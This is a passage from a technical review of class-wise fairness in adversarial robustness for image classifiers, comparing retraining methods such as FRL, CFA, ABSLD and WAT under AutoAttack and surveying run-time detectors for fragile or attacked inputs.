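ε_k ← ε_k · exp( α · (boundary error of class k − average boundary error − τ) ).

The printed formula leaves out the average, probably by mistake. As printed, it would enlarge the radius of every class, since even automobiles have a boundary error far above 5%. If α is 0.05, τ is 5 points and a class's boundary error stays 15 points above the average, its radius grows by 0.5% per update, from 8/255 to about 9.8/255 after 40 updates. Xu and colleagues cap all radii at 16/255.

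These are their results under PGD at 8/255, with τ at 5 points:

| Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| FRL, weights only | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, radii only | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, weights and radii | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Changing the radii raises the average most, perhaps because the network trains on larger attacks. Changing the weights helps the weakest class slightly more because it reduces ordinary errors, though it hardly lowers the highest boundary error.

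*CFA* (2023) adjusts the radii in the opposite direction. It starts from the idea that each class has its own best training settings and gives weak classes a smaller radius:

ε_k = (λ + robust accuracy of class k) · ε.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, a class with 25% robust accuracy trains at 6/255 and a class with 70% trains at 9.6/255. CFA also averages the network's parameters over many epochs but leaves out epochs in which the weakest class scores below a threshold. This helps because worst-class robust accuracy can vary considerably from one epoch to the next.

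In the one-dimensional example, enlarging the weak class's radius works better. Training the wide class at 0.75 and the compact class at 0.25 gives them error rates of 26% and 23% under an attack of 0.5, while swapping the radii gives 45% and 4%. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for two normally distributed classes and recommend a larger radius for the harder class. Their method, DAFA, also shifts weight from easier classes to harder ones that resemble them.

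The experiments by Ma and colleagues seem to support CFA, since cats became less robust under FGSM as the training radius grew. But the radius grew for every class at once, so the experiments don't show what would happen if only the cats had a larger radius. A larger radius can also make a difficult class too hard to learn, which can't happen when the only thing to learn is a threshold.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and Yao, 2023) introduces Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), which adjusts attack strength for each class so that the altered images lie near the decision boundary. BAT also spreads the attacks more evenly over the possible wrong classes.

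### Sharper labels and fewer shared confusions

A soft label divides its probability among several classes, such as 80% on cat and the other 20% spread over the remaining nine classes. Zhao and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 with 80% on the correct class for every class, then raised that share to 95% for hard classes and lowered it to 65% for easy ones. Under PGD, the robust accuracy of the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average barely changed, from 52.1% to 52.4%.

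Their full method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), takes the soft labels from a teacher, a larger robust network whose outputs a smaller student network learns to reproduce. Each class k has a temperature T_k that divides the teacher's logits. Suppose the teacher gives a cat photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
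| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

All temperatures start at 1. After each epoch, ABSLD compares the student's loss R_k on attacked images of class k with the mean R̄ over all classes:

T_k ← T_k − 0.1 · (R_k − R̄) / (largest difference from R̄ among all classes).

If the hardest class also has the largest difference, its temperature falls by 0.1 per epoch and reaches the lower limit of 0.5 after five epochs. This makes its labels sharper, so the student's predictions have to change more to match them. The student's loss combines the gap between its predictions and the teacher's on attacked images with the same gap on unaltered images, and each kind of image has its own set of temperatures.

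Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, instead penalise the largest singular value of a confusion matrix. Each entry in the matrix is the share of one true class's images that the model assigns to one wrong class under attack, and the entries for correct answers are set to 0. The entries for a true class add up to its robust error. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can lengthen a vector.

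With two classes, the largest singular value is the higher of the two error rates. With K classes, the worst-class error is at most √K times the largest singular value, so reducing that value lowers the limit on the worst-class error. The limit is loose, since a singular value of 0.2 with ten classes only guarantees a worst-class error below 64%. The method avoids explicit weights because a class's robustness on training images can differ from its robustness on new ones, so weights based on training images may favour the wrong classes.

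### Gains and losses under AutoAttack

Zhi et al. and Zhao et al. each compared their method with older ones on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Zhi et al. also tested at 8/255, and the similar baseline scores suggest that Zhao et al. did too. The scores are average and worst-class robust accuracies under AutoAttack, and only those from the same team are directly comparable.

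| Training method | Average (Zhi) | Worst class (Zhi) | Average (Zhao) | Worst class (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAT, 2025 | 46.6% | 32.3% | – | – |
| ABSLD, 2025 | – | – | 50.3% | 31.0% |
| DAFA | – | – | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| WAT | 46.8% | 30.9% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| CFA | – | – | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, weights and radii | 46.1% | 26.4% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| BAT | 44.9% | 21.9% | 48.2% | 20.7% |
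| CFOL | 43.0% | 22.1% | – | – |
| RSLAD | – | – | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% | 46.4% | 16.8% |

CFOL also increases the weight of the worst class. RSLAD is the distillation method that ABSLD extends, without separate temperatures for each class.

Compared with standard adversarial training, the best class-specific methods raise the worst class by about 14 points. But TRADES, a general method, raises it by 6 to 9 points on its own and also raises the average. The benefit of class-specific training is therefore only what it adds to a good general method.

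WAT uses the TRADES loss, so TRADES is its natural baseline. WAT adds 6.4 points to the worst class in Zhi and colleagues' comparison and 3.6 in Zhao and colleagues'. ABSLD adds 5.5 points to RSLAD. The table's version of CFA, also built on TRADES, adds only 0.8 points to the worst class, though it raises the average by 2.2. DAFA and FRL, which give harder classes larger radii, add more to the worst class than CFA does. This is weak evidence that harder classes should get larger radii, because the methods differ in several other ways.

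Some methods lower the average only slightly. CODAT loses 0.4 points against standard adversarial training, and ABSLD loses 1.0 against RSLAD. WAT loses more, between 2.2 and 2.7 points against TRADES. The average includes the improved class, whose gain offsets part of the loss in the others. Without the lowest class in each network, the other nine lose about 2.0 points on average with CODAT, 1.7 with ABSLD and 3.7 with WAT in Zhi and colleagues' comparison. These figures are approximate because a different class may be the weakest after retraining. Individual classes may also lose much more than these averages.

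Accuracy on unaltered images can fall too. With CODAT, it drops from 83.8% to 80.6%, while the weakest class gains one point. With ABSLD, it stays at about 83%, and the weakest class gains nearly two points.

### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of them do. Zhi and colleagues also tested their networks with 100 steps of PGD. These are the gains in worst-class robust accuracy over standard adversarial training, in percentage points:

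| Method | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CODAT | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| WAT | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| CFOL | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| FRL | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| TRADES | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| BAT | 4.1 | 3.1 |

CFOL is the exception and loses two-thirds of its gain. An attack that directly reduces the correct class's lead had already cut the gain to 3.2 points, so CFOL's apparent robustness came largely from the way PGD uses the loss.

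Sun and colleagues report that BAT raises worst-class accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Under AutoAttack, the gain over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was 3 to 4 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Zhi and colleagues found that BAT lowered worst-class accuracy from 31.9% to 15.8% and average accuracy from 47.3% to 24.6%. They used the official code but, as a rival team, may not have found the best settings for a new dataset. Every comparison here has the same weakness, because each was run by a team presenting its own method.

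Some AutoAttack scores are also too high. In Zhao and colleagues' results, BAT has a robust accuracy of 48.2% under AutoAttack but 47.5% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. For CFA on a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, the figures are 50.7% and 48.6%. If both attacks used the same network and radius, the true robust accuracy is at most the lower score.

Differences of one or two points between methods mean little, because the standard error of a 30% score is about 1.5 points here and retraining with another seed can change the score further. The two teams' scores for WAT's worst class differ by 1.4 points, the same as CODAT's lead over WAT. Zhao and colleagues also saved each network at the epoch with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness. If they chose that epoch using the test images, all their scores are somewhat too high, especially for networks whose worst-class robustness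 fluctuates a lot.

With more classes, the gains are much smaller. On CIFAR-100, Zhi and colleagues raised worst-class robust accuracy from 1% to 2%, which is one more image out of 100. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD raised the average robust accuracy of the ten weakest classes from 3.7% to 5.6% but lowered overall robust accuracy by 1.1 points. Even after the best retraining in this comparison, an attack succeeds on about 94% of the images in those classes.

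### Adjusting individual images

Class-specific methods treat all cats alike, although some cats are far more robust than others. MMA training, which Ding and colleagues introduced in *Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) Training* (2018), gives each image its own radius:

- If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, it trains on that image as it is.
- If the network classifies the image correctly, an attack looks for the nearest adversarial example, and the network trains on that.
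- If the nearest adversarial example is further away than a preset limit, the image drops out of this part of the loss.

With a fixed radius of 8/255, an attack can push an image whose critical ε is 1/255 far beyond the decision boundary, but it cannot succeed on one whose critical ε is 12/255. MMA training instead works at each image's boundary and pushes it outwards. It uses an attack to find that boundary, so an image gets too large a radius when the search performs poorly.

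*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), known as GAIRAT, keeps one radius but gives more weight to images near the boundary. It estimates how near an image is by counting the PGD steps needed to change its label. If an attack of n steps first succeeds after m, the image's weight before normalisation is

½ · ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2m/n) ) ).

With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that fails after three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that lasts for seven has a weight of 0.02.

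GAIRAT's first results were very good under PGD, but a stronger attack reduced them sharply. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by a constant inside the attack, as Temperature-PGD does. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 44% for a network trained only on CIFAR-10. The network has little reason to become confident about images that get almost no weight in training, and ordinary PGD is a weak attack on such images. The apparent gain was therefore largest on these images.

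*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives less weight to the most damaging changes. The method draws several adversarial versions of an image and weights each in proportion to exp(−c · loss). With c = 1, two versions with losses of 1 and 3 get 88% and 12% of the weight. The method is meant to improve average-case robustness, and the paper reports that it does so consistently.

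The derivation implies that the exact weights would cancel the effect of choosing adversarial versions, leaving the average loss under ordinary random noise. In theory, then, the method trains on random noise but draws more samples from the harmful part of it. There is no reason to expect this to raise an image's critical ε by much, although the approximate weights used in practice may preserve some of the adversarial effect.

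Retraining methods that give more weight to the least robust images also give more weight to any mislabelled images among them, which reinforces those errors in the network. It therefore makes sense to check the labels of these images before retraining.

### Changing the data instead

Correcting labels takes little work, but wrong labels in the test set can't account for a large gap between classes. If 1% of a class's test images have the wrong label, correcting them changes its robust accuracy by about one point at most, while the gap between cats and automobiles is more than 40 points. Wrong labels in the training set can do more damage, because the network has to bend its decision boundary around each mislabeled image, which may leave nearby images with correct labels closer to the boundary.

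Collecting more images of a weak class has two effects. First, it gives the class more weight. If the new images resemble the old ones, doubling the number of images in the class has the same effect on the average loss as doubling the class's weight. In the one-dimensional example, that alone makes the two error rates equal, but it raises the compact class's error rate. Second, new images can provide information that the old ones lack, though photographs like the existing ones may add little. Tian and colleagues found that cats on white backgrounds were more robust, so photographs of similar cats against many backgrounds may help the network rely less on the background.

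When new photographs are hard to get, altered copies of existing ones are a substitute. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, identify hard examples and augment them by adding varied versions to the training set.

Merging classes can raise the scores most, if the application doesn't need to tell them apart. If "cat" and "dog" both counted as "pet", robust accuracy on the cat images that Tian and colleagues attacked would rise from 26.2% to as much as 51.6% without any retraining. The true figure would be lower, because an attack aimed at the merged class could cause some of the cats now mistaken for dogs to be classified as frogs or deer instead.

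Merging two classes makes sense when confusing them does no harm. A driver-assistance system might treat two kinds of parking sign alike, but it can't merge the 120 and 130 km/h limits if it has to set the car's speed. The distances to each wrong class, as in Bosman and colleagues' one-to-one verification, show whether merging would help. Merging removes most of a weak class's errors if it is close to only one other class. Cats in CIFAR-10 seem to be close to four, so the merged class would have to cover most of the animals.

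## Run-time checks on individual inputs

Even after retraining, a network has some fragile inputs, so a deployed system may need to check each input as it arrives. The system doesn't know the input's true class. It can measure how easily the predicted label changes, or how often it changes among similar images, but not whether the label was right. A run-time check can therefore find unstable predictions, but it will miss a wrong prediction that is stable.

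Errors that persist when an image is slightly changed can be common. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, such as slight blur and JPEG compression, to retinal scans. A ResNet-18 kept its label in 91% of cases, although only 63% of its predictions were correct. The figure is still about 90% without the 2-degree rotation, which left these small images unchanged.

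### Weak points under natural variations

*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) introduced the idea of warning users about individual inputs that are not robust to natural variations. An image's "neighbours" are versions of it rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction. Its neighbour accuracy is the share of these versions, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. If the network is right about the original and four of five neighbours, neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. An image is a weak point if its neighbour accuracy is below a cut-off of 0.75 or 0.50. Like average-case robustness, neighbour accuracy measures how common failures are, but with rotations and shifts instead of pixel noise.

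Zhong and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks classified about 90% of unaltered test images correctly, yet 42% of test images were weak points at the 0.75 cut-off and 20% at 0.50. Part of this weakness probably comes from the training, which included small shifts but no rotations. For most images, neighbour accuracy was similar across networks. It differed by less than 0.2 between any two networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images.

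Weak points tended to lie closer to other classes in the network's internal features. The weaker a point was, the more classes its neighbours were spread over. For example, one photograph of a bird received a different wrong label at each of three angles. Each of these two patterns is the basis for a detector.

DeepRobust-W is a white-box detector, meaning it needs access to the classifier's internals. Zhong and colleagues generate 50 neighbours for every training image, label the image as weak or strong, and train a small network to predict that label from the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. At run time, the check takes one pass through the classifier and one through the small network.

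DeepRobust-B is a black-box detector and needs only the predicted labels. It generates 15 neighbours of the input and computes

λ = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²,

where p_k is the share of neighbours that the classifier assigns to class k. If all neighbours get the same label, λ is 1. If three of five versions are labelled "bird" and two "cat", λ is 0.52, and if the labels split two, two and one, it is 0.36. DeepRobust-B flags inputs with a low λ.

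The first two columns of figures below are for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at the 0.75 cut-off, calculated from the published counts. The last two are averages over all nine networks.

| Detector | Weak points caught | Alarms that are correct | Average F1, cut-off 0.75 | Average F1, cut-off 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-W | 75% | 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| DeepRobust-B | 93% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
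| Low confidence | 24% | 86% | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The comparison puts confidence at a disadvantage because Zhong and colleagues used a fixed cut-off that flagged about 1,400 of the 10,000 images, while DeepRobust-W flagged 4,600. A looser cut-off would have caught more weak images. For one Fashion-MNIST network, about 71% of the test images were weak, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.83, just below DeepRobust-W's 0.86.

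DeepRobust-B does so well at the 0.75 cut-off partly because it samples the same kinds of variation that define a weak point. It lacks only the true label, which matters more at the 0.50 cut-off. If 60% of an image's neighbours get the right label and 40% get the same wrong one, λ is 0.52, and it is also 0.52 if the shares are reversed. Both images are weak at 0.75, but only the second is weak at 0.50. In the worst case, all of an image's neighbours get the same wrong label, so its neighbour accuracy is 0 but its λ is 1, the same as for a perfectly robust image.

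This also creates a problem with the published rule, which sets the threshold at the highest λ of any weak point in a labelled set. A single weak point with a λ of 1 would make the detector flag every image. DeepRobust-B flagged only about half of the CIFAR-10 images, so Zhong and colleagues either had no such point in the labelled set or used a different rule.

Checking 15 neighbours took about 0.5 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in batches of 100. The check would take longer per image with larger networks or when images are processed one at a time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns that checks with several passes per input may not suit systems with tight limits on time or power. Zhong and colleagues consider DeepRobust-B impractical for self-driving cars. Their tests on three networks that predict a steering angle covered only DeepRobust-W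 and used artificial rain and fog as the variations. At the 0.75 cut-off, DeepRobust-W's F1 scores were 0.79, 0.54 and 0.42, and about half of the alarms were false for the network with the lowest score.

### Whether stability adds anything to confidence

Kalita and Singh revisited the question to find predictions that are already wrong, rather than images that might fail after a change. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for a score that combined label stability with changes in confidence and 0.700 for label stability alone. The stability checks also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

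They explain this with an inequality. If a change to the image moves the logits by Δ, the label can change only if

lead of the predicted class ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.

The lead can be computed from the unaltered image alone, so a stability check adds information only if the logits move more for wrong predictions than for correct predictions with the same lead. On clean images the difference was slight, with an AUROC of 0.515.

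This doesn't contradict the results of Zhong and colleagues, because many weak points are classified correctly in their original form. For a single scan, the main question is whether the answer is right, and confidence is a better guide to that than instability and takes less computation. Instability is a problem in itself when a camera is about to see the same sign from a slightly different angle.

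Stability also helped when confidence was misleading. The stability score separated clean images from those attacked with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. Stability also helped under noise corruptions, but not under other kinds of corruption.

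The same inequality gives a cheap statistical guarantee:

1. Take n images, which need no labels, and apply the six mild changes to each.
2. For each image, record √2 times the largest movement of the logits.
3. Sort these values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Accept a new input only if its lead is above the threshold.

With 1,000 images and a β of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. The probability that the system accepts an input whose label would flip under one of the six changes is then at most 5%, if new inputs resemble the calibration images. This 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the system accepts only 20% of them, up to a quarter of the accepted inputs could be unstable. The guarantee also covers only these six changes, not every change within a radius.

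### Rejecting what the network can't certify

Complete verification covers every change within a radius but is far too slow to run on live inputs. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) instead builds a fast certificate into the network. Its GloRo networks have an extra output, ⊥, which means "not certified".

For each class i, let K_i be an upper limit on how much the logit f_i can change per unit of ℓ2 distance, anywhere in the input space. Within a radius ε, the logit of the predicted class j can fall by at most K_j·ε, and that of another class i can rise by at most K_i·ε. The network therefore accepts its prediction only if

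f_j(x) − f_i(x) > (K_i + K_j) · ε for every other class i.

If both limits are 4 and ε is 0.2, the lead must exceed 1.6. Any two accepted inputs with different labels are then more than 2ε apart, with a zone of rejected inputs between them.

Ordinary networks are usually too steep for this check to work, because their limits are so high that almost no lead is large enough. Leino and colleagues solve this by treating ⊥ as an extra class that is never the right answer. Training then penalises the network whenever it can't certify a training image, which keeps the limits low. They calculate the limits once, after training, so the check takes almost no extra time.

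On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a GloRo network classified 77.0% of test images correctly before any rejections, almost nine percentage points less than an ordinary network. It classified correctly and certified 58.4% of the test images, and rejected another 18.6% that it had also classified correctly. Checking the whole test set took 0.4 seconds.

Some of the rejections were unnecessary. The network's accuracy under PGD was 69.2%, so up to 10.8% of the test images may have been correctly classified and robust but still rejected. The follow-up paper *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that a loose limit can cause such rejections. A second, tighter verifier could recover some of them. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) runs a fast verifier first and a slower one only on the inputs that remain uncertified. In one MNIST example, the slower verifier alone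 certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes, while the two together certified 36% in 72 minutes. This is still too slow for a live system, but it could work for inputs that don't need an immediate result.

### Inputs that are unusually easy to attack

Most attacks stop soon after the label changes, which leaves the altered image just across the decision boundary, where a further small change can flip the label again. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, use this to detect attacked images. Their detector attacks every incoming image and counts the steps until the label changes. If clean images take μ steps on average, with a standard deviation of σ, it flags an input when

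(steps − μ) / σ < −1.28.

If the step counts for clean images have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, the check would flag any image whose label changes in 34 steps or fewer. It would flag 10% of clean images if their step counts follow a bell curve.

The method is best at detecting attacks that change the image as little as possible. On one CIFAR-10 network, the estimated distance to a different label was 0.385 for clean images and 0.0005 for images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the detector separated the two with an AUROC of 0.998. For the single-step FGSM attack, which can move an image well past the decision boundary, the estimated distance was 0.274 and the AUROC was 0.71.

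In a test on another CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught 93% of attacked images but flagged about 26% of clean ones. On ImageNet, a version that measures changes in the ℓ2 norm caught 96.7% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 11.5% of clean ones. The detector queried the network an average of 65 times for each clean CIFAR-10 image and 14 times for each attacked one. It could save time by stopping as soon as an image has lasted longer than the threshold.

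A clean image from the low tail of its class can be as close to a boundary as an attacked one, so the detector also flags fragile clean images and can't tell them apart from attacks. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) reports that distance to the boundary is a useful sign of vulnerability in adversarially trained networks but means little in networks without such training. In an ordinary network, the distance may still reveal an attack that leaves an image hundreds of times closer to the boundary than usual, but be a poor guide to which of two clean images is more fragile.

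### A threshold for each predicted class

Zhao, Yang and colleagues use one threshold for all classes, so their 10% false-alarm rate is only an average. Weak classes would get more of the false alarms. Suppose a system predicts two classes equally often, and distances to the boundary are log-normal with s = 0.5 in both. The median distance is 0.03 in the weak class and 0.06 in the strong one. These are two ways to flag 10% of all inputs:

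| Rule | Threshold | Weak class flagged | Strong class flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.019 for both | 19% | 1% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.016 (weak), 0.032 (strong) | 10% | 10% |

To set a separate threshold for each class, a developer can measure validation images with the same attack that the live system will run and group them by predicted class rather than true class, which is unknown for live inputs. Each group should include images that the network wrongly assigns to that class, since live inputs will include such images too.

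If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n distances in a group, the distance for a new input from the same distribution falls below it with probability k/(n + 1). With 1,000 images, the 100th smallest distance gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%. With only 50, even the smallest distance gives about 2%, so there isn't enough data to set a threshold for a 1% rate.

Separate thresholds for each class equalise false alarms but not protection. In the example, the system accepts an input at 0.017 if it predicts the weak class but flags one at 0.030 if it predicts the strong class, although the second input withstands almost twice as much change. An attacked image that the system assigns to the weak class is also checked against a lower threshold.

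If the system must tolerate a known amount of sensor noise, the threshold should be the same for every class, and the many rejections in the weak class reflect a real weakness. A GloRo network works this way because it has a single ε. Separate thresholds for each class are better for finding inputs that are unusual for their class. A system can also combine the two by flagging any input whose score is below either a fixed minimum or its class threshold.

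### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are weak, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 weak ones and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are correct.

Published detectors have the same problem. Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*, present DeClaW, which looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, it recognised 96% of attacked images and 93% of clean ones. This is how often alarms would be correct if only 1% of inputs were weak or attacked and the published error rates stayed the same:

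| Detector | Looks for | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Alarms correct at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-B, CIFAR-10 ResNet | Weak points | 93% | 5% | 15% |
| DeClaW, CIFAR-10 | Attacked images | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Attack as Defense, ImageNet | Attacked images | 96.7% | 11.5% | 8% |
| Attack as Defense, CIFAR-10 | Attacked images | 93% | 26% | 3% |

A detector that catches 90% would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of the other inputs for half of its alarms to be correct.

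In its own test, 95% of DeepRobust-B's alarms were correct because about half of the images were weak points. But a system that flags half of its inputs is not much use. A stricter definition of weakness makes weak inputs rarer, so a larger share of alarms are false, while a looser one leaves more inputs to handle. Developers should estimate how common weak inputs are in real use before they choose a threshold.

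*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores past inputs and raises an alarm when two similar ones have received different labels. Waiting for this direct evidence avoids most false alarms, because at least one label must be wrong if the two images are close enough to show the same thing. Clemont doesn't need access to the network's internals. On a network with more than 350 million parameters, it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision.

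Clemont can't flag an input until a similar one has appeared, and unrelated photographs are rarely similar enough. It therefore works better on video, where consecutive frames are nearly identical, or on repeated attacks on the same image, than on a stream of unrelated pictures.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All of these detection rates can fall when an attacker tries to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Many earlier detectors worked well against standard attacks but failed against attackers who took them into account. A detector meant for security therefore needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

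Kalita and Singh ran such a test and found that an informed attacker could evade their stability check, but the attack then succeeded much less often. Zhao, Yang and colleagues also tested informed attackers. On CIFAR-10, their detector reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 0%, but only when combined with adversarial training and a second detector for large changes. Manohar-Alers and colleagues acknowledge that DeClaW still needs such a test.

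Certificates such as GloRo's hold for every change within the certified radius, whatever the attacker knows. An attacker can still make larger changes, or cause the system to reject inputs that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

### After a flag

The simplest response is to abstain, which makes sense if a safe default exists. A driver-assistance system could keep the last confirmed speed limit until it gets a clearer view of the next sign. But abstaining can hide a weak class. A system that rejects most cat images may be very accurate on the few it accepts, so developers should report the rejection rate for each class next to the accuracy on accepted inputs.

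A second model can check the flagged inputs. If it had the same error rates as the first detector in the 1% example, and its errors were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 weak inputs and 99 of the 990 false alarms. The share of correct alarms would rise from 8% to 45%, but the system would miss nine more weak inputs. The real gain would be smaller because some images are fragile for both models. This overlap should be smaller if the second model has a different design and training data. If the two models disagree about the label, the system still has no way to determine which is right, so it has to abstain or refer the input to a person.

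People are rarely fooled by the tiny changes that mislead a network, so human review is the most reliable response when there is time for it. In Kalita and Singh's example, a radiology system passes doubtful cases to a person. Clemont shows the reviewer the earlier inputs that conflict with the new one, which makes the problem easier to see.

The number of false alarms limits how well this works. In the 1% example, a reviewer would look at 12 images for every weak one and might start to approve them without much thought. Asking for the reviewer's own label before showing the network's prediction helps prevent this. Developers can also use the reviewer's answers as true labels for live inputs, to recalculate the class thresholds and find which classes cause the most alarms.
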